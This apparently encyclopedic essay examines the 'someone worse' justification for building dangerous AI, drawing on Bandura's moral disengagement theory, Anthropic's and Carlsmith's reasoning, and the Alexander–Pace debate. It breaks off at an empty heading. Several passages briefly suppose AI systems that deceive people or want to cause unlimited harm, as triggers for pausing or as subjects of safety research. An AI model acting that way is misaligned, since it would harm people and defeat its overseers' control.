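# Moral disengagement and the argument "if not us, someone worse" among technologists

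## The argument and the theory of moral disengagement

The "someone worse" argument is the claim that taking part in dangerous work is justified because those who would otherwise do it would cause more harm. People who build technology they consider dangerous often give this as their reason for continuing. Moral disengagement is the psychologist Albert Bandura's name for the ways people switch off self-condemnation for harmful conduct without giving up their moral standards. Several of the ways he lists look much like the argument. A technologist who makes the argument might therefore be reasoning soundly about consequences or making excuses, and would use the same words in either case.

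Technologists who make this argument reason roughly that the technology is coming whatever they decide, and that if the people who worry about it stay away, people who worry less will do the work and the result will be more dangerous for everyone. They would therefore rather do the work themselves, and do it carefully.

Anthropic, one of the companies developing the most capable AI models, has put the argument in writing. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, Askell and Carlsmith concede that the company is building what it believes may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. They deny that this is a contradiction and call it "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about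 safety.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described the same reasoning but no longer accepted it. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic see the dangers clearly but are "locked in a race" because they believe that any competitor who won would be less responsible, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at the company, replied in a personal capacity that AI developers keep building out of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Of these two motives, only the fear of competitors is the "someone worse" argument.

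### The five premises

The argument has more parts than its slogan suggests:

1. Somebody will build the technology whether or not we do.
2. Those who would build it in our place are worse, in the sense that they would cause more harm.
3. Our taking part changes who builds it, or how they build it.
4. That change outweighs any harm our own work adds.
5. Nothing else forbids us to take part.

If all five hold, taking part is justified.

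Premises 1 and 2 concern the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if a person or company had not acted. People usually state these two, but premise 3 is easier to overlook, and it does not follow from them. A careful company can enter a field of careless ones and simply add one more developer, without displacing the others or changing what they do. To satisfy premise 3, the newcomer has to fill a place that a worse developer would have filled, or change how the others behave. Askell and Carlsmith appeal to both. They do not want to cede the frontier, and they write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

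Premise 3 also applies differently to a company and to one of its employees. Anthropic may be pivotal, meaning that its choice alone changes the outcome, but a single engineer there is not. If the engineer leaves, the successor is likely to be another applicant to Anthropic who is about as careful. The engineer therefore cannot automatically claim that a successor would be worse, even if the company can claim this about its rivals.

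Premise 4 compares the gain with the harm that taking part adds. In a competitive field, some of that harm may come through race dynamics, the tendency of competitors to move faster and take more risk because of one another. Even a careful entrant can contribute to these dynamics by adding another competitor.

A much worse rival can justify taking part even when it is doubtful that the rival would replace us, but a slightly worse one justifies very little unless replacement is nearly certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that only one developer will end up building the technology. Our project would carry an 8 per cent chance of disaster, the rival's would carry 10 per cent, and q is the probability that the rival steps in if we refuse. Refusing then carries a risk of q × 10 per cent, so taking part is safer only if q is above 0.8. Somebody who is 75 per cent sure that the rival will step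 in ought, on these figures, to refuse. If the rival's risk were 40 per cent, the threshold would fall to 0.2.

Premise 5 is there because some objections are not about the total amount of harm. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports one such objection from Coxon, that private companies should not be deciding alone to develop this class of capability. A person could accept premises 1 to 4 and still hold this view. Coxon left the industry even though he seems to accept part of premise 2. He says Anthropic's staff grasp the danger, while OpenAI's "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

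### The replacement excuse

People often confuse the argument with the replacement excuse, a similar but weaker claim that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the same thing anyway. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, gave this excuse when he told the New York Times that he regretted his life's work. Fortune (2023) quotes him as consoling himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have." His statement does not imply that somebody else would have been worse.

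If the replacement excuse, that someone else would do the work anyway, is true, then refusing would not prevent the harm, and one reason for refusing is gone. But the excuse gives no reason for taking part, so people who use it must have some other reason, such as the salary or an interest in the problem. "Someone worse will do it" is itself a reason to take part. It could persuade a person who gains nothing from the work and would much prefer to do something else, and if it is sound, refusal is the choice that needs defending.

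The two claims also fail under different conditions. The replacement excuse needs only premise 1 and a successor who does about the same harm. This makes it easier to study in a laboratory, where an experimenter can make replacement certain. The someone worse argument fails if the rivals are about as careful as we are, even when everything else holds, and it then reduces to the replacement excuse.

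In practice, people switch between the two claims. Coxon attributed the someone worse argument to Anthropic's staff, but in the same post he asked his former colleagues whether they should keep their heads down because "it’s happening anyway", which is the replacement excuse. According to The Next Web's summary, the researchers believe that a competitor will move faster if they stop. That could be either claim, depending on whether moving faster also means causing more harm.

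### Bandura's theory

Bandura thought that psychologists had focused too much on how people reason about moral dilemmas and too little on how they behave. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) describes ordinary moral conduct as a process of self-regulation. People adopt standards of right and wrong, monitor their conduct, judge it against those standards and the circumstances, and respond with self-respect or self-reproach. Much of this happens before they act. A person who expects to feel guilty for breaking their own standards tends not to break them. Bandura calls this expected guilt or self-reproach a self-sanction.

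Bandura argues that self-sanctions work only when something activates them, and that people can keep them inactive by how they interpret the situation. He uses this to explain why people with the same standards behave so differently. He cites research in which adolescents who differed widely in delinquency did not differ in their abstract moral values. On his account, armies turn civilians into dedicated fighters without changing their personalities or standards, because the recruits come to see this particular killing as right.

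*Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture notes on the theory, says that people derail their self-regulation in advance, by foreseeing self-reproach and working around it. The notes add that reasoning plausibly plays a part in most of the mechanisms. A person can reason their way into disengagement one step at a time, so a well-reasoned version of the "someone worse" argument does not prove that the person's self-sanctions are still at work.

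Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, sorts the eight mechanisms of moral disengagement by whether they act on the conduct, the agent's responsibility, the consequences or the victims.

Three of the mechanisms of moral disengagement change how a person sees harmful conduct. Moral justification ties it to a worthy purpose, as when soldiers see themselves as preserving world peace. Euphemistic labelling gives it a harmless name, so that dead civilians become "collateral damage". Advantageous comparison makes it look acceptable by setting it beside something worse. Bandura illustrates this with Frank Terpil, an American arms dealer who supplied torture equipment to the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin. When an interviewer asked whether he had qualms, Terpil answered that the people at Dow Chemical surely had not thought about the consequences of selling napalm.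 Bandura considers these three mechanisms together the most powerful set because they can remove guilt and also let people take pride in doing harmful work well, once they have tied it to a high purpose.

In displacement of responsibility, people attribute their actions to an authority or outside pressure rather than to themselves. Nazi camp commandants, for example, claimed that they were only carrying out orders. In diffusion of responsibility, people feel little responsibility because many share in the act. Bandura describes a prison guard who assisted at 126 executions. The guard's whole task was to strap the convicts' legs to the chair, and he explained, "I wasn’t the executioner".

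People can also engage in what Bandura calls disregard or distortion of consequences, in which they avoid looking at the harm, play it down or dispute the evidence for it. Tobacco companies did this for years when they denied that nicotine is addictive. The remaining mechanisms concern the victims. Dehumanisation denies them human qualities, as when Greek torturers called their victims "worms". Attribution of blame makes the suffering their own fault, as when a thief reasons that people who leave their things lying about have only themselves to blame.

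Bandura thinks that the mechanisms usually operate together and take hold gradually. The guard at first thought about the executions after getting home, but by the end it was "just another job". Bandura's examples are mostly atrocities and crimes, so the theory starts from conduct whose wrongness is already settled. A technologist who argues that someone worse would otherwise do the work disputes that doing it is wrong.

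### The 1996 study of schoolchildren

Before the 1990s researchers had no good way of measuring disengagement. For *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) wrote a questionnaire and gave it to 799 pupils, aged 10 to 15, at four public schools in a community near Rome. The pupils marked their agreement with 32 statements, four for each mechanism, on a three-point scale. One statement for advantageous comparison was "It is okay to insult a classmate because beating him/her is worse." A statement for displacement was that children are not to blame for swearing when all their friends do it, and one for diffusion was that a child who had only a small part in the harm a group caused is not to blame.

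The pupils described their own behaviour, and their teachers and mothers rated it too. Classmates circled the names of three children who fight a lot, insult others and often hurt them.

Pupils who accepted more of the excuses tended to behave worse, whoever rated their behaviour. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 a perfect one.) Among the elementary school pupils, disengagement correlated with aggression at 0.52 when the pupils rated themselves, 0.46 when classmates rated them, 0.38 when mothers did and 0.22 when teachers did. Among the junior high pupils, it correlated with self-reported delinquency at 0.45, which means that differences in disengagement go along with about a fifth of the differences in delinquency. Its correlation with expected guilt and the wish to make amends was only −0.18, or about 3 per cent of the differences. This is rather weak support for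 the central step of the theory, since disengagement is supposed to stop people feeling guilty.

The answers also gave no sign of eight separate tendencies. A statistical analysis found one common factor, and even that accounted for just 16.2 per cent of the variance in the answers, so Bandura and colleagues added everything up into a single score. They did compare the four groups of mechanisms, with these results:

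| Where the mechanisms act | Correlation with delinquency | Correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| The agent's responsibility | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| The consequences | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| The victims | 0.39 | 0.33 |

Advantageous comparison is in the group of mechanisms with the highest figures, while displacement and diffusion are in a group with much lower ones. This difference supports only limited conclusions, because the figure of 0.42 covers comparison, moral justification and euphemism together. The pupils also used comparison and euphemism less than the other mechanisms, which the researchers attribute to the cognitive skill both require. Adult engineers presumably have more of that skill, but a study of children cannot show how they use it.

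The direction of cause is also unclear. The researchers measured everything over a few days, and a pupil who already gets into fights has a reason to believe that fighting is fine. Bandura and colleagues tried two alternative models in which an aggressive disposition comes first. Both fitted the data far worse than their own, but neither model had the misbehaviour itself producing the excuses. The researchers advised some caution about cause and cited as support laboratory experiments in which displaced or diffused responsibility made people more punitive. The paper acknowledges that those experimenters manipulated the conditions but did not measure disengagement, and only presumed that it explained the effect.

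*Moral Disengagement*, a companion lecture on the evidence for the theory, cites a later study of adults in which McAlister, Bandura and Owen compared American attitudes before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Disengagement and support for military force both rose, and the attacks appeared to increase that support only by increasing disengagement. Because both attitudes changed over time, the link between them is harder to explain by saying that one type of person happens to hold both. But people may still have wanted war first and found the justifications afterwards.

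Fairly little carries over from the Italian schools to adult professionals. The study supports the idea that a general readiness to accept excuses goes with harmful behaviour that other people notice. But the questionnaire's statements concerned hitting, stealing and lying, and no pupil had to judge whether a rival would do something worse if he or she held back. An engineer's work is usually legal, its harms are uncertain and in the future, and the engineer's comparison with a rival may be true. A high score on the questionnaire would not show whether an engineer's reasoning about rivals was an excuse.

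### Where the mechanisms resemble the premises

Premise 1, that somebody will build the technology regardless, is close to displacement of responsibility, which Bandura and colleagues define to include social pressure as well as the dictates of others. In Bandura's standard cases, a commander gives orders. Nobody orders an AI company to train a larger model, but competitors can put pressure on it to do so. A developer who describes a race that no one company can stop cites that pressure as a subordinate would cite orders, and leaves out the developer's own decision to train the model.

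Premise 2 is an advantageous comparison, in that it sets our conduct beside that of somebody worse, but it also makes a causal claim, that the worse thing will happen if we hold back. Terpil's remark about napalm only contrasted his conduct with that of Dow Chemical, whose sales would have been the same whether or not he sold anything to Amin. Bandura also discusses comparisons that include a causal claim. He describes people who first judge the peaceful options to be ineffective and then argue, from the "actual or anticipated threats" of their adversaries, that their own harmful acts will prevent more suffering than they cause. His example is the portrayal of the American war in Vietnam as saving the population from Communist enslavement. If a rival company replaces the adversary, this argument is very close to premises 2 and 4 combined. Bandura calls such calculations "slippery" because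 the future is uncertain and because people who already prefer a violent option tend to judge the threat to be more serious.

Diffusion of responsibility resembles the part of premise 4 that treats the harm we add as small. Terpil's trade depended on manufacturers, warehouse operators, licence brokers, shippers and banks, and Bandura observes that each could see its own piece of the business as decent and legitimate. Someone who tunes one component of a model, at one of several companies building similar models, can likewise believe they would contribute almost nothing to any disaster. This reasoning fits the replacement excuse well but the someone worse argument less well, because premise 3 requires that our taking part make a real difference, and a person whose role is too small to add much harm usually can't prevent much either.

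## The view that taking part is justified

The most careful defenders of taking part accept that they are helping to build something that could kill a great many people, but they argue that the world is safer with them in the industry than without them. Anthropic makes this argument, as does the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of its employees. The blogger Scott Alexander makes it as an outsider, and he thinks careful people do harm when they urge one another to quit.

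### Anthropic's reasons for building

Askell and Carlsmith refer readers to an older and longer statement, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), for more on the "calculated bet". *Core views* argues that safety research needs the most capable models, a reason for building them that has little to do with keeping rivals out. Some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how those methods change as models grow. Anthropic expects that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only people working with large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

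This reason still depends on somebody else building the technology, because otherwise there would be no hurry to make it safe. But it requires only that rivals be likely to do less safety research or to put less of it into their products, not that they be reckless.

Anthropic acknowledges that research on large models could speed up the deployment of the technology it fears. Its answer in 2023 was that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable and had delayed releasing Claude. It trained the first version in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and began deployment once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. These safeguards limit how much Anthropic's results help other developers, but they do less about rivals who speed up because they see its products selling well.

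Anthropic also described when it ought to stop. If advanced AI is easy to make safe, it matters much less who builds it. If making it safe is hard but feasible, a careful developer's research might prevent a catastrophe, and the case for taking part is strongest. If making it safe is impossible, nobody should build the technology, and Anthropic's role would be to gather the evidence and warn others. The company adds that signs of this could be sudden and hard to spot, so it should assume that safety may be impossible until it has sufficient evidence otherwise. This rule is demanding, though Anthropic itself would judge when the evidence is sufficient.

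Askell and Carlsmith also concede in the constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure, but they add, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless." Someone displacing responsibility would cite the competitive pressure and leave out that last statement. Still, the statement is easy to write, so it is weak evidence about how anyone at the company makes decisions.

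Anthropic's chief executive makes a more geopolitical version of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He wants a "race to the top", in which a company shows that careful work can succeed commercially and so pushes its rivals to compete on safety. By then he had also concluded that companies must improve their models more slowly, and in November he disclosed a training delay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

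If the race to the top works, Anthropic can make the technology safer without displacing any competitor. Some of Anthropic's critics partly agree. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices, and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

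### Carlsmith's decision to join

Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character, and he later wrote parts of the constitution. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains the move. In it, he puts the probability that advanced AI destroys "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing human extinction or disempowerment, or of playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly". He also thinks no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The most promising plan he knows of depends on the problem turning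 out to be easier than feared or, failing that, on AI systems solving it for their makers.

Amodei counts the benefits of AI among the reasons to build it. Carlsmith does not think that medical or economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He writes that the only viable justifications appeal to "the possibility that someone else will develop it anyways instead". If all other developers stopped, he would therefore see no justification for Anthropic to continue towards superintelligence. He supports a global restraint that would stop all developers, including Anthropic.

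Without that restraint, Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world. A frontier company is unusually well placed to study the newest models and publish the results, demonstrate frightening behaviour, set norms for the industry and argue for regulation or a pause. He judges that the value of such actions outweighs what Anthropic adds to race dynamics, the speed of development and risky deployment. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He points out that the comparison must also include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, which might be more useful. He also distrusts any account of the company's good influence that relies on it acting well even when that would cripple its business.

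That last doubt is serious because the action that might matter most would also require the greatest sacrifice. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. In the LessWrong discussion of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers asked what conditions would call for this, and one quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, another contributor to the constitution, who was speaking only for himself. Karnofsky would stop if an AI could cause unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody could tell whether it wanted to, he would ask what a pause could achieve, and whether the world would take the warning seriously or "laugh at them and continue the race". A company will probably face these unclear cases most often, and in them Karnofsky's decision depends on what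 its rivals would do.

One could object that the race exists only because every company reasons like this. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma: each party does better by racing whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. Perhaps, then, each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow, and stop. Carlsmith replies that some developers profess beliefs and intentions which suggest that they would race regardless. Their choices do not depend on the kind of reasoning that would lead Anthropic to stop, so Anthropic cannot treat its own decision as settling theirs. This reply works for such developers, but the objection still largely applies between Anthropic and a competitor that shares its worries.

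### The employee's decision and the kind of work

Carlsmith separates the question of whether he should join Anthropic from whether Anthropic does more good than harm. He would be willing to work at a company that does net harm if his own work there did good. He writes that an employee by default strengthens whatever the institution is doing, so a person who joins a harmful one should expect to do harm, though the good done by particular work can outweigh this.

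Even then, the work might be wrong for reasons other than its consequences, and here Carlsmith relies on an intuition. He thinks of people he knows who do safety work at Anthropic, such as Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, and it seems to him that they are acting rightly. He adds the condition "if such an intuition is reliable", with good reason, since he knows these people and was about to work with them.

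Separating the two decisions helps safety researchers much more than it helps other staff. A researcher who studies whether models deceive people could do good inside a company that does harm overall. An engineer who makes the models more capable adds directly to the danger, and can justify the work only on the grounds that it gives safety researchers models to study, keeps Anthropic at the frontier and earns the company influence. That justification fails if the company's case for competing is wrong.

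The two kinds of work are hard to separate, however. Anthropic divides its research into "capabilities", "alignment capabilities" (methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods really work). It notes that people in the field have long argued over whether developing reinforcement learning from human feedback was safety research. In this technique, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers those people prefer, which also made models more commercially valuable. Anthropic believes that developing it was safety research, but work that makes a model both safer and easier to sell can also speed up the race. Carlsmith's own job serves both purposes, since Claude's values are part of the company's safety effort and its product. He thinks some people in AI safety have been "overly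 purist" about the risk that safety work accelerates capabilities, but grants that there are arguments on both sides.

### Carlsmith's precautions against fooling himself

Carlsmith worries that working at Anthropic will distort his judgement, because people absorb the views of those around them and because his income will depend on the company. He had published many of his core views on AI before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who see things differently. Anthropic agreed that he would need its approval only for writing specifically about his work there, and he would treat losing his freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his shares lose value. He also criticises the company in the essay, for example for its past use of secret agreements that barred departing staff from disparaging it.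 He warns that people can use the same justification badly, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and "I want to be part of the action".

A reader asked Carlsmith why he would accept shares at all, since someone who evaluates Claude's design might have to conclude that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. It could bias his judgement, and it could also tempt someone who saw the situation clearly to put their own interest first. He decided to accept the shares for now and keep the decision under review. His reasons included the money he could donate, but also security, help for his family and the freedom to fund his own projects.

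Most of these precautions rely on Carlsmith noticing that his views have drifted, and the drift itself would make that difficult. He declined to rule out moving closer to his colleagues' outlook because they might turn out to be right, which is reasonable. His earlier publications are a better safeguard, because other people can compare them with what he says after some years at the company.

### Scott Alexander's case against telling people to quit

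In autumn 2026 Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published "Against SURA". SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his label for a view that he thought had become the consensus among many people who worry about AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition. Under SURA, a company that takes the dangers seriously must stop, even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should quit, whether they work on safety or capabilities, even if their employer is better than its competitors. A country that takes the dangers seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others, such as China, to race on. Alexander objects that SURA comes "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

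Alexander supports a global pause, which he calls Plan A. His second choice is for the most safety-minded companies to arrange a pause among themselves. His Plan C applies if there is no global pause. The careful companies would move as fast as they can, reach very powerful AI with as much of a lead as possible, and use that lead to make it safer. They would release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful competitors overtake them (quoted in Buterin, 2026). *Contra Scott on SURA*, by Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, objects that this is functionally the same as any other plan for the good side to win a race.

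Plan C needs careful companies at the front, and people inside them who will insist on using the lead for safety. Urging such people to quit removes them from those companies. One engineer who leaves Anthropic changes little, because the company can hire somebody with similar views. This weakens an individual employee's case for staying, but the company could not find such replacements if every careful engineer quit. Alexander's point is therefore a stronger objection to a successful campaign for resignations than to any single resignation.

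Mowshowitz summarises Alexander as believing that Plan A would be best but probably will not happen, so that much of humanity's chance of a good outcome would have to come from Plan C. SURA gives up much of that chance to make a global pause more likely. Whether this trade improves the overall odds depends on how likely Plan C is to succeed, as some made-up numbers show. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a global pause, and humanity comes through safely 90 per cent of the time with a pause and 50 per cent of the time under Plan C without one, the overall chance of safety is 58 per cent. If a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause to 30 per cent but cuts Plan C's success rate from 50 to 30 per cent, the overall chance falls to 48 per cent. But if Plan C's success rate starts at 10 per cent and the campaign cuts it in the same proportion, to 6 per cent, the overall chance rises from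 26 to about 31 per cent.

So a person's judgment of SURA should depend heavily on how likely they think careful companies are to make superintelligence safe during a race. Alexander accepts this, and thinks SURA makes sense only on some combination of assumptions: that safety is close to hopeless, at least under Plan C; that racing is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help bring about a pause. He doubts the last assumption enough to think SURA hurts even Plan A. If it does, SURA is the worse choice on any of the figures above. These calculations are irrelevant to whether racing is wrong in itself.

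Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for the failure of Plan A is Alexander's strongest point, but he doubts that SURA does the damage Alexander describes. He concedes that it would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it in full, but he expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C on balance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objects that Alexander's definition does not allow for a company that pauses and then resumes if nobody follows. Much of the force of Alexander's post comes from that definition. He has a good case against an unconditional duty to quit, but a weaker one against the view that a few well-publicised resignations would do more good than harm.

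### The analogies

Alexander answered Buterin with four comparisons, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes in full. Alexander thinks both main American parties are dishonest, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and would not want their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win. He thinks war is evil, but he would not ask Ukraine to surrender, good people to desert its army or good manufacturers to stop supplying it. He would like every country to give up its nuclear weapons, but he would not want one country to do so alone while its enemies keep theirs. He hates Twitter but stays because bad people would dominate it if good people left. He admits that none of the comparisons is perfect.

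Pace replied with his own cases, most of which change one of Alexander's so that the better side does the same forbidden thing as the worse side.

Pace replaces Ukraine with Mexico, where drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government. A group of citizens also arms, planning to overthrow the government before the cartels can, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Both groups are preparing a coup, whereas in Alexander's example both armies kill people but one is defending its country and the other is invading its neighbour. Most people think that a country may do the first but not the second.

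The nuclear powers in Alexander's comparison already have their weapons and can keep them without using them. Pace imagines a world in which firing more than 100 warheads would cause human extinction. One country secretly races to build enough warheads to threaten everybody and seize power, and another races to make the same threat first. In this case, acquiring the power to threaten extinction is the offence, and both countries are committing it.

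Pace imagines a version of Twitter so addictive that its users are dying, and the deaths might eventually amount to an extinction. A competitor with the same properties hopes to attract everyone and then fix its product. A considerate person who posts on the real Twitter does no harm, but anyone who helps the imagined competitor grow is helping to kill people. Of Pace's cases, this one is closest to Plan C.

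Pace offers no counterpart to Alexander's election example. Voting for the Democrats is not itself one of the things Alexander holds against the parties, and one of the two will win whether or not he votes. Pace's final case is openly about AI. In it, a company that used to work on AI safety starts building a doomsday device, on the grounds that its people are more upstanding than the competitor's and slightly smarter about safety.

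Alexander's analogies fit if careful AI development is permissible but risky, while Pace's fit if it is wrong for anyone to build the technology. Neither writer uses the analogies to argue for the assumption behind them.

Pace changes a second feature, which weakens his examples about Mexico and nuclear weapons. In both, he asks what a government should do after it has stopped the worse party. By then nobody worse is left, so the "someone worse" argument gives no reason to spare the citizens' militia. Alexander could agree that the government should arrest them all, since he wants governments to stop every developer, but he is asking what to do while the cartels are still arming. In the social media and doomsday cases, the rival is still active, which makes them fairer tests of Alexander's view.

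Carlsmith's description of Anthropic is closer to Pace's cases than to Alexander's. Someone who believes that their employer has a serious chance of causing human extinction cannot easily compare working there to casting a vote, and Carlsmith does not try to. He accepts that Anthropic is imposing a risk that no private company should be in a position to impose, but he argues that the danger is probably smaller with Anthropic in the industry. To conclude that taking part is permissible, he also needs a reason why people may impose such a risk on others to reduce the total risk. He leaves most of that question open, offering only his intuition about the safety researchers he knows.

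## The view that the argument works as moral disengagement

Carlsmith worried that working at Anthropic would distort his judgement. Some critics think this has already happened to many people in the industry. They think the "someone worse" argument weakens self-sanctions, so that a person can keep believing that nobody should gamble with human extinction while helping a company that may be doing so, and feel little guilt.

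*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post on a forum for people who worry about AI, describes people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they would do it most safely. According to the post, they will find a reason not to support an international halt if asked. In *AI virtues*, Hagendorff (2020) lists moral disengagement among the psychological forces that keep AI practitioners from acting on their own principles. Both are arguments and offer no new data.

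The critics' claim is about why people believe the "someone worse" argument and what the belief does for them afterwards, so it can be right even if the argument is true. Rivals may really be worse, and a person may still cling to that fact mainly for the relief it brings.

### The rival as a standard

Suppose an engineer believes that nobody should build a machine that might kill everyone. The engineer's own work fails that standard. The argument adds a second standard, what the rival would do, and the same work looks good by comparison. If the engineer then stops applying the first standard, work that is only less bad than the rival's starts to feel good.

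The sound version of the argument also compares us with the rival, but only to choose between two options. Someone who picks the lesser of two evils has still picked an evil, and we would expect that to trouble them. Carlsmith seems to judge Anthropic both against its rivals and on its own, since he defends it without playing down the danger it poses. On the disengagement view, most people who make the argument are less careful, and let the comparison determine how they feel about their choice as well as what they choose.

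A rival also makes a poor standard because its conduct can get worse. A company might test each model for six weeks before release while its rival tests for three. If the rival cuts its testing to one week and the company responds by cutting its own to three, the company tests for half as long as before. But its staff could feel prouder, because it now tests three times as long as its rival instead of twice as long. Bandura describes the general effect, in which one's own conduct appears more benevolent the more flagrant the other side's is.

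People are not good at judging who is worse, either. Hagendorff cites research in which people rated their own ethics relative to other people's on a scale from 0 to 100, and most gave themselves more than 50. People show the same bias towards organisations they belong to. Staff of AI companies who accept premise 2 are making this kind of judgement. The employees of every frontier AI company could sincerely believe that theirs is the most careful, and at most one group would be right. Since one group could be right despite the bias, the bias is a reason to look for outside evidence about rivals, not to assume that all the companies are alike.

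The choice of analogy can also affect how people judge a threat. Bandura cites a study by Thomas Gilovich in which people judged how the United States should respond to a totalitarian country's threat against a small one. They favored more intervention when the crisis was likened to Munich, where the democracies appeased Hitler, than when it was likened to Vietnam. Alexander's comparison of careful AI companies with Ukraine, and Pace's comparison of them with a militia planning a coup, could sway readers in the same way, whether or not they are good arguments.

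### The race as the author of the act

Displacement of responsibility often starts with a change of grammatical subject. Bandura observes that people hide their part in an act by describing it without an agent, or by making an object the agent. He quotes a driver who had demolished a telephone pole and told the police, "The telephone pole was approaching." In the same way, "We are training a larger model" becomes "the race is forcing everyone to train larger models".

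*Plan 1 and Plan 2* reports that, according to the physicist Max Tegmark, people who favour racing to superintelligence typically call it inevitable because of some combination of capitalism, weak regulation, China and "Moloch", a nickname for competition that leaves every competitor worse off. These pressures are real, but capitalism cannot accept responsibility for anything. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, the experimenter ordered participants to hurt another person and told them that he took full responsibility. The participants gave up responsibility to someone who at least claimed it, whereas an engineer who passes it to the race leaves it with nobody.

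People who displace responsibility may still work carefully. Bandura thinks the best functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but hardly any accountability for the effects of their actions. A researcher could test a model very diligently for dangerous behaviour while holding the market responsible for the decision to train it. So careful work, even on safety, is poor evidence that somebody's self-sanctions are active.

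### Decisions that nobody makes

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, interviewed 44 AI professionals, 13 of them twice, in 2021 and 2023. They found participants through the attendance lists of online AI events. Simon (a pseudonym), who sells AI tools for customer service, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" and said that no one has full accountability for the whole process. Asked about conflicts between goals, such as fairness and accuracy, participants consistently said that the choice belonged to other people and institutions. Marco, who holds a senior post in AI policy, saw his role as telling others that they would have to choose and assuring them, "We will not be holding either choice against you."

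Tricia Griffin interviewed more than 40 senior AI developers for a doctorate on their ethical agency. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says that hundreds of people may contribute to one product, and that the "plausible deniability" of having made only a small part makes it easier to go along. She also thinks companies benefit when developers see themselves as replaceable cogs who don't need to ask ethical questions.

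The "someone worse" argument can spread responsibility even more thinly, because it lets people at each level treat the level above as fixed. An employee assumes the company will go ahead anyway and decides only whether to work there. The executives assume their rivals will go ahead anyway and decide only whether to keep up, and the rivals' executives reason the same way. Together they build the technology without any of them having to decide that it should exist.

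Carlsmith treats the employee's decision and the company's as separate questions, and he answers both. A colleague who adopted the separation but answered only the first could morally disengage by leaving the company's decision to the executives and thinking only about the job.

### Staying ahead as a duty

Comparison, displacement and diffusion weaken guilt, and moral justification can also redirect it. If humanity is safer when a careful company leads, then raising money, training a larger model and releasing it sooner help to protect humanity, and a colleague who wants to slow down is putting people at risk. An engineer who accepts this will expect to feel guilty about stopping, so the self-sanctions still work but now push the engineer to continue.

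Such a duty has no obvious end, because a company must defend its lead for as long as it has a rival. Alexander's Plan C does set an end, because the careful companies would use up their lead making AI safe. But they would have to slow down while less careful competitors caught up, after their staff had spent years treating a shrinking lead as a failure. Carlsmith doubts whether Anthropic would drop out of the race when it should, and that doubt applies to the same moment.

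The duty is also flattering. In the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, one commenter lists ten biases that might lead people to work within the race for bad reasons. They include a wish for wealth or importance, an inability to do nothing, and annoyance at people who "make you feel bad". The commenter suspects that feeling important or in control matters more than money. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, paying AI researchers less would do little to make them more objective.

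### What developers say about their work

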